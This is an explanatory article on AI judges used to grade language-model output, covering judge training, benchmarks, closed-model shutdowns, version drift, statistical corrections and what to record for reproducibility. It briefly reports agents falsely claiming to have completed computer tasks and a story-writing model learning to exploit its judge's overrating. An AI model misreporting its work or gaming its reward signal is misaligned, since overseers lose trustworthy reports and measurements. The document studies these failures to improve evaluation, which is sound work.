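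Suppose six of eight sampled verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and that pair provides no training signal.

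To discourage position bias, the researchers put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and also rewarded the judge for getting both right. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) doubled the reward for correct outputs when the majority verdict was right in both orders, but later found that this had practically no effect. Doubling every positive reward in a group also doubles the average and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

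Their study also compares copying a larger model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had to choose the better of two stories written by people. It scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after copying a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The labels came from another trained judge, which matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The scores therefore measure agreement with that judge, not literary taste, but the difference between the two training methods is still large.

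Human feedback can supply checkable verdicts too. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the open model DeepSeek-V3 to turn written comments from more than 7,000 annotators into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a piece of code was readable. They kept a judgement only if the other annotators had made a similar one. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time. When using the judge, the user can name the quality to grade, a task that early fine-tuned judges handled badly.

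*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) takes another route to flexibility by training 8- and 20-billion-parameter judges on many grading tasks at once.

### JudgeBench

JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. GPT-4-class models wrote 350 of the response pairs and Claude 3-class models wrote 270, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). The two responses in a pair look similar in quality, so style gives the judge little help. Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance.

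Whitehouse and colleagues tested judges on the 350 GPT pairs and on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs closer to instruction-following judging. One of its instructions is to write a one-sentence summary of fewer than 15 words that includes the word "stuff". A judge got credit for a pair only if it was right in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Judge | Access | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
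|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| J1 8B | open base | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | open | 46.0% | 54.6% |
| J1 70B | open base | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| o1-mini | closed | 64.2% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 68.9% | 71.7% |

Training raised accuracy on FollowBenchEval by 17 or 18 points for both model sizes. The larger J1 judge scored above the closed model o1-mini on this test but below it on JudgeBench. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so the 6-point lead over o1-mini is uncertain, but the gains over the starting models are too large to be due to chance.

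The gains were smaller on a set of pairs from IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as word counts. J1 improved on its base model by 5 points at 70 billion parameters and by about 1 point at 8 billion.

The R1-distilled model learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that were not specifically about judging, and it scored slightly lower on JudgeBench than the ordinary Llama. J1 needed far fewer examples because its examples taught judging directly. DeepSeek-R1, an open general-purpose reasoning model, scored higher than J1 on both tests without special training as a judge.

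Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues reported 81.4% on JudgeBench, the top score on its leaderboard as of 24 September. By then, closed judges no longer outscored open ones on the benchmark. However, JudgeBench measures how well a judge finds correct answers, so a high score is weak evidence that the judge will notice when a good essay is too long.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased messages from real users, so a judge is less likely to have already seen them. In five of the benchmark's six parts, the judge must find the one correct response among four.

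The precise instruction-following part adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each prompt, and a program checks which response obeys it. The "focus" part follows LLMBar in using wrong responses that answer a slightly different prompt. Other parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The sixth, "ties", tests whether a judge prefers every correct answer to every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

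The benchmark also includes reward models, which output a number without a written verdict. They can rank responses, but most can't apply a new rubric or explain a score, so they can't always replace a judge. The table gives results in percent.

| Grader | Type | Precise instructions | Focus | Mathematics | Average of six |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | open reward model | 66.3 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
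| LMUnit, from Qwen2.5 72B | fine-tuned judge | 54.4 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit, from Llama 3.1 70B | fine-tuned judge | 48.8 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed general model | 61.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed general model | 57.5 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed general model | 41.9 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

The specialised graders lead on average, largely because of their scores on the focus part. Early fine-tuned judges did worst on this kind of item, and training had apparently corrected the weakness by 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained well ahead in mathematics. The precise instruction-following part has only 160 items, so each score there has a sampling error of about 4 points.

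A leaderboard entry does not establish that a judge is open. When Wang and colleagues tried to run the two LMUnit judges in 2025, the download pages were empty placeholders. The underlying Qwen and Llama models were public, but outsiders could not repeat the test without the trained versions.

### New subjects for trained judges

Training still doesn't guarantee good judgement on unfamiliar material. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise flaws in formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check them. When judges graded proofs individually, Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to judge, scored 96% on flawed proofs that contained Python code but only 10% on long, wordy ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% and 60% on the same two types. Over five kinds of error, Selene averaged 47%, GPT-5.2 45% and RISE-Judge-7B 12%. The gap between Selene's best and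 worst results suggests that length could still mislead a trained judge.

On the legal benchmark in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% and the untuned Qwen3-235B scored 81.5%. Two fine-tuned graders built on Qwen3-8B scored between the untuned Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters (77.8%) and 30 billion parameters (79.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have raised scores about as much as a moderate increase in model size.

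### A small judge for computer-use agents

*OSReward*, the July 2026 test of whether judges can tell if an AI agent has completed a computer task, makes the strongest recent case for a small open judge. The paper also presents two open judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, trained from Qwen3.5 models.

Several strong models judged a large collection of agent runs, and a run was kept only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. This left about 97,000 training examples with written reasoning. The set deliberately included many failed runs, because untrained judges tended to accept failures. The open models were trained first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning on cases in which an agent wrongly claimed success.

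Requiring the teachers to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they all share. The reinforcement-learning stage used the same labels, so it could not remove shared errors either. The benchmark is still a fair test of the result because people labelled its 1,019 separate runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
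| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.7% |
| Average of 17 closed judges | 86.1% | – | – | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |

OS-Shepherd-9B reached the closed-model average, but that average includes old and light models such as GPT-4o. The best closed judges scored 3 to 4 points higher than OS-Shepherd-9B, and on the hard set it trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by more than 9 points. A judge that rejected every run would score about 70% on the hard set, since most of those runs failed. Judging the full set cost $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B and about $100 with Claude.

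These results help show whether lenient judges lack ability or only apply too lax a standard. Training made Qwen better at telling failures from successes as well as stricter, since its balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3%. If it had only become stricter, it would have rejected about as many additional successes as failures. On three older benchmarks held out of training, Qwen again caught more failures, but its balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change there was mostly in strictness.

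The training also failed to teach some kinds of grading. When rating how efficiently an agent had worked and how well its actions matched the request, OS-Shepherd-9B did little better than a judge that always gave the same rating.

### Accurate judges as training signals

Developers often want an open judge so they can train other models with its verdicts, as OS-Shepherd's creators did. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is an imperfect guide to how useful it is for training. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before choosing a story with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but training with the verdict-only judges produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

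With 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. A likely explanation is that a writer gradually learns to write stories that its judge overrates, and these may look nothing like the stories in the accuracy test. The comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ratings themselves came from a third judge, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

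Training against a judge can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't reward. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained an unreleased 26-billion-parameter judge that beat a 235-billion-parameter one on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. When they used it to train another model, that model lost some of its capabilities, and a further round of training restored 81% of what was lost.

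## Replacing a closed judge and repeating an evaluation

A reader of a published score may want to run the same evaluation on a new model. With a closed judge, they can do this only while the owner keeps the judge available, and OpenAI has already shut down the GPT-4 versions used in much of the early research on judges. An open judge avoids this problem if it grades well enough and the evaluator records everything else that affects its verdicts.

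### What evaluators use

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 130 that identified their judges, 71 used only closed models, 26 used only open ones and 33 used both. GPT-4o was the most common judge, used in 34 studies, followed by GPT-4o mini in 17. DeepSeek-R1, the most common open judge, was used in 11.

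Li and colleagues report that the use of open judges accelerated from mid-2025. Much of that increase comes from growth in the whole field, which produced 7 studies in 2024 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Among studies with identifiable judges, the share using an open model, alone or alongside a closed one, rose from 43% (37 of 86) before 2026 to 50% (22 of 44) in those two months.

Medicine may not be typical, because hospitals often can't send patient records to an outside company. Medical researchers therefore have a reason to choose an open judge even if a closed one is more accurate.

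### Open judges inside two benchmarks

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) asks models for long professional documents, such as summaries of court cases and clinical notes. Experts wrote or checked a rubric for each of its 11 tasks. The rubric for a case summary includes the cause of action and the remedy sought. One model extracts these items from a response, and the judge compares each item with the matching one from an expert's reference text.

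The standard judge was GPT-4o. Ruan and colleagues wanted an alternative because closed models cost a lot at scale, require sending sensitive text to outside servers, and can change without notice. They measured how closely the scores from open judges correlated with GPT-4o's:

| Open judge | Average correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 |
| Majority verdict of the three small models below | 0.82 |
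| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |

The three small judges worked better combined than individually, but a single large judge did better still. Correlations were lowest on the two legal tasks, where the researchers recommend a large judge. They used Qwen2.5 72B to extract items from responses but kept GPT-4o as the judge for the published results.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) switched to an open judge in *AudioBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about speech and other sounds. The judge compares a written answer with a reference answer, without access to the audio. On three datasets, the scores from Llama 3 70B had a rank correlation above 0.85 with those from GPT-4 Turbo. Prometheus 2 agreed less with GPT-4 Turbo than the general-purpose Llama did. All the answers in this comparison came from one audio model, so the comparison doesn't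 show whether Llama and GPT-4 Turbo would rank different audio models in the same order.

OpenAI scheduled that version of GPT-4 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026. Researchers can still run AudioBench with Llama 3 as the judge, but they can no longer repeat the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo that justified choosing Llama 3.

### Agreement with GPT-4 is not accuracy

Both comparisons use a GPT-4 model as the standard. Ruan and colleagues call GPT-4o's scores the "ground truth", after checking its verdicts against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, another closed model. A high correlation therefore shows that an open judge imitates GPT-4o well, but not that either judge is right.

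Suppose GPT-4o is right on 85 of 100 pass/fail checks and an open judge agrees with it on 88. On each of the other 12, exactly one of the two is right. With the same 88% agreement rate, the open judge's accuracy could be as low as 73%, if GPT-4o is right on all 12, or as high as 97%, if the open judge is right on all 12.

A small amount of human labelling can show which judge is more accurate. Where two judges give the same pass/fail verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. People would need to label the 12 of the 100 checks on which the judges disagree. If they sided with the open judge on eight and with GPT-4o on four, the open judge would be four percentage points more accurate. People would still need to label a sample of the other checks to find out how accurate either judge is overall.

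Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average score from the most lenient model, the open Llama 3.3 70B, was 219 points higher than the average from the strictest, the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing a judge with one that correlates equally well with human scores can therefore change every score in a benchmark.

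### What an exact repeat requires

To repeat a judged evaluation exactly, a researcher needs the original responses and the same version of each of the following:

- The judge's weights, at the same numerical precision.
- The full grading prompt, including the rubric, any examples and the order of the responses.
- The decoding settings, which control how the judge picks each token. Temperature is the most important. At 0 the judge always picks its most likely token, while higher values give the other tokens more chance. A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices.
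- The software that runs the model, and preferably the same type of hardware.
- The parser that turns the judge's reply into a verdict, and the rule for replies it can't read.

Outsiders using a closed judge control the prompt, the parser and some of the settings, while the owner controls the weights, hardware and software. Many owners offer dated snapshots, but a snapshot only helps outsiders repeat an evaluation while the owner continues to run it.

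### Retired judges

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists when the company shuts down each model. Many of the judges in the studies described so far appear there:

| Closed judge | Shutdown date | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 27 October 2025 | Top adversarial score in the 2024 test of 38 judges |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 26 March 2026 | Standard of comparison for four early fine-tuned judges |
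| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | Among the best in the 2024 test of 38 judges |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | Standard of comparison for AudioBench's judge |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | Settled disputed labels in RubricEval |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | Highest average in the 2024 test of 38 judges |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Helped select items for RubricEval |

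The January shutdown also covers GPT-4o mini and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The May 2024 version shut down in October, so no standard GPT-4o snapshot will remain. The two most common judges in medical evaluation will shut down on the same day.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but this won't help most people who want to check a published result.

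Shutdown dates can be confusing. OpenAI's list gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 two shutdown dates, in March and October 2026. A user replying to OpenAI's forum post *Deprecation notice* pointed out that OpenAI had already shut the model down in March.

Some services replace a retired model without stopping the evaluation. Make, an automation platform, announced in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that workflows using the retired GPT-4 versions would keep running, with GPT-4.1 answering the requests. The menu might still show the old name, so an evaluator who copied it into a paper would report the wrong judge. Starting in November 2024, Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, moved some customers with automatic updates enabled to a newer version of GPT-3.5.

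Access can also fail during a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Keeman and Keeman had planned to use a preview version of Gemini Flash as one of their judges of psychological safety, but they switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash before collecting data because Google's limit of about 8.5 requests per minute made the preview impractical.

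### How far a new version moves the scores

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models, all run through Amazon's cloud service. The essays, rubric and prompt were the same for both models in each pair:

| Change of judge | Access | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | closed | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | closed | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | closed | −19 |
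| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | closed | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | open | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have dropped by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, with no change in the students' writing. The judge's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so checking it would not have revealed the drop.

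Switching to a new open model also changes scores, as the Llama pair shows. However, an evaluator who has the Llama 3.3 weights can keep using them as long as suitable hardware exists, but one who relied on Sonnet 4 could not keep using that model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter. Older and newer versions of three open models scored research proposals, and the paper compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. Rerunning the same version also changed the selection somewhat, because the judges' output was randomised. The last column shows how much more the selection changed between versions than between reruns.

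| Change of judge | Change in average score | Top 30% replaced | Excess over a rerun |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 27B to Qwen3.6 27B | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | no clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 standard deviations higher | 59% | 14 points |

Changing Gemma's version had the largest effect on the selection once rerun noise is taken into account, even though Gemma's average score hardly moved. The new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

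Mistral Small 3.2 failed in a different way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the model could still distinguish good from bad when it reviewed code. Testing a new judge on one kind of text therefore may not show whether it will work on another.

In a comparison of two dated snapshots of closed models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. For 33% of the proposals, one model gave a passing score and the other a failing one.

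Using a fixed snapshot keeps a closed judge from being updated, but its verdicts can still vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning one fixed version of Claude Sonnet changed its verdict on 5.16% of items, and rerunning another changed 14.71%. Switching between the two versions changed which model ranked higher in about 5 of 45 pairs on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark.

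### Was it the judge or the model?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot every month and its pass rate falls from 78.5% to 72.5%. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have changed. To find out, the developer can save a set of old responses and have the judge grade them again each month. Those responses stay the same, so a clear change in their scores must come from the judging.

This check also catches changes that a fixed snapshot can't prevent. *Who Drifted* (2026) stages one such change by keeping the same judge model but giving it a new prompt, with instructions to penalise every error and choose the lower score when unsure between two. The model's name and version would not show this change.

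The check doesn't need many responses. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Evaluators should therefore decide how small a change would matter to them before choosing how many responses to include.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before any switch. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, evaluators shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently, they should regrade the old responses with it or keep the old judge. If it only shifts all the scores up or down, they can correct for the shift. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these rules after seeing part of their data, so the rules still need testing on judge changes chosen by someone else.

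### Correcting a measured pass rate

In the chatbot example, suppose the true pass rate was 70% in both months. The old judge passed 95% of good responses and failed 60% of bad ones, so it wrongly passed the other 40%. Its measured pass rate was

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.785, or 78.5%.

The new judge also passes 95% of good responses but fails 80% of bad ones. It measures

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.725, or 72.5%.

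The new judge's result is more accurate, but a reader who compared the two figures would still conclude that the chatbot had got six points worse.

If the judge's error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

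Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. To estimate them, people label a sample of responses and the evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. Suppose they label 200 responses and find 140 good and 60 bad:

| | Good responses passed | Bad responses failed | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
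| Old judge | 133 of 140 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 78.5% | 0.385 / 0.55 = 70% |
| New judge | 133 of 140 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 72.5% | 0.525 / 0.75 = 70% |

The correction recovers 70% for both judges, but real samples won't match the judge's true error rates this closely. If the old judge had failed 32 of the 60 bad responses in the sample, the corrected rate would be 65.9%, and if it had failed 40, the rate would be 73.2%. A published result should therefore include a confidence interval that accounts for error in both the human-labelled sample and the main test.

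Very small samples can produce impossible corrected rates. If a sample has only five bad responses, the old judge might by chance fail just one of them, and the corrected pass rate would be −10%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three human labels of the rarer kind, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unreliable when a judge passes good and bad responses at similar rates. If a judge passes 95% of good responses and 85% of bad ones, the correction divides by only 0.10, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. For the old judge in the example, the same error would become about 1.8 points.

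### When the correction is worth using

In the example, humans labeled 140 of the 200 responses good, which gives an estimate of 70% for the true rate. If the sample was random, this estimate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for the old judge has a standard error of about 4.2 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other responses. For one chatbot, the evaluator would therefore do better to ignore the judge and report the human result.

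Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the same labels. In its simplest form, it corrects the judge's pass rate on all the responses by the difference between the human and judge pass rates on the labelled sample. The old judge passed 78.5% of the sample and the humans passed 70%, so this form subtracts 8.5 points from the judge's overall rate. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. In the example, it would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points with the old judge and 2.1 with the new one.

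With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can reuse the judge's error rates for other chatbots without collecting new labels, whereas PPI++ needs labelled responses from each chatbot. But reuse assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every chatbot. This isn't always true, as Llama 3.1 8B's uneven errors on ProfBench showed.

Neither replacing a closed judge nor repeating an evaluation corrects individual verdicts, and the overall rate can be accurate even when many of them are wrong. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled out and moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

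The same limit applies to scores on a scale. At a pass mark of 600, the strictest cheap judge in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. About a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong, so it was unfit to decide a student's result on its own.

### Why the same weights can give different verdicts

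Downloading a judge's weights fixes the most important part of the evaluation. Several other things can still change its verdicts.

In Sunkavalli's study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Only one judge became completely consistent.

Batching can change a judge's verdict even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that batches requests, processing several together, may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests arrive at once. The differences are tiny, but they can change the verdict if the judge assigns almost equal probabilities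 to `PASS` and `FAIL`.

People often quantise a model to save memory, which means storing each weight with fewer bits and so rounding it. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Rounding can change verdicts or break the output format, as happened when Keeman and Keeman compressed their judge. A quantised copy is in effect a slightly different judge, so it needs its own test against human labels.

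Software uses a chat template to add the special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn begins and ends. If two programs use different templates, the judge receives different text from the same prompt. Some templates also insert a default system message or switch on a reasoning mode.

Many people run open models through a cloud company because they lack the hardware. The company chooses the precision, template and software, and may change them without notice. An evaluation that uses a hosted open model can therefore be nearly as hard to repeat as one that uses a closed model, although a researcher who suspects a change can download the open model's weights and check.

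Reproducing a judge's scores exactly or averaging repeated scores does not make the judge accurate. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two scores per essay were enough for a stable result from every judge. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge had larger errors than a second trained human rater.

### Privacy and hardware

Researchers can run an open judge without sending any text to another company. This was one reason Keeman and Keeman built theirs, since conversations about mental health may contain information that a clinic can't legally share. But sending these conversations to an outside host of an open model raises the same privacy questions as sending them to OpenAI.

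Running a judge locally requires enough memory to hold its weights. Each weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, so the approximate requirements are:

| Judge size | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 72 billion parameters | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A judge needs memory for its weights and for the text it reads. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one good consumer graphics card, while one with 72 billion needs at least two 80 GB data-centre cards at 16 bits. The largest open models, such as Mistral Large 4, need a whole server or several, which few university groups own. Small judges are the easiest to run privately but also the most likely to grade badly.

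Low prices for open judges usually come from hosts that spread the cost of hardware over many customers. The roughly 100-fold saving on ProfBench was a difference in service prices and did not include the cost of buying a server. Someone who grades a few thousand short responses once will usually spend less by paying for a service. A private server makes more sense for a group that grades constantly or can't send its data off-site.

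### When a closed judge is the better choice

Exact repetition matters most for a public benchmark, where people compare scores from different years. It matters less for a one-time decision, such as which of two chatbot versions to release. In that case, people should use whichever judge is most accurate on a sample of their own data. That may well be a closed judge, as it still was for long coding sessions in June 2026.

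In published research, the conclusion often matters more than the individual verdicts. A finding that one model follows instructions better than another is stronger if three judges agree on it than if one judge reproduces it perfectly. A researcher can also use a closed judge for the main results and run an open judge on the same responses. Later researchers can then run the open judge on new models and compare the results with its original scores, even if the closed judge is no longer available.

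Saved output from a closed judge remains useful after the model is retired. Other researchers can check how the parser handled each reply, compare the verdicts with new human labels, or recalculate the results with a different rule for ties. However, they can't find out how the judge would have graded a new response.

### What to record and release

A model's name isn't enough to identify a judge. A record for an open judge might look like this:

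```
Judge:        Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with the revision hash of the download
Precision:    16-bit, not quantised
Software:     inference program and version; type and number of GPUs
Template:     the model's own chat template, unmodified
Decoding:     temperature 0; at most 512 new tokens
Prompt:       full text and rubric, in a released file
Order:        each pair judged in both orders
Parser:       released code; one retry, then counted as an error
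Human check:  200 responses, two raters; error rates for good and bad
Dates:        12-14 November 2026
```

A revision hash is a string that identifies one exact version of a model's files. It is safer than a name because a developer can replace a template or weight file without renaming the model. Zhang and Yang identified their open judges by revision hash and also released the random seed for every call.

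Researchers using a closed judge should record the dated snapshot, the hosting company, the settings and the dates of the run. A name such as `gpt-4o` is an alias, which the owner can point to a newer version. Researchers should also save the details the service returns with each reply, since these may be the only evidence of which model answered.

The most useful thing to release is the judge's complete, unedited output, along with the responses it graded and the human labels. Sunkavalli released all 110,571 replies from the essay study, and Zhang and Yang released 14,882. Copyright or privacy can prevent researchers from sharing the graded texts. Sunkavalli couldn't redistribute the English essays, so the release contains their scores, their official ID numbers, and a program that checks whether another researcher's copy is identical to the original.
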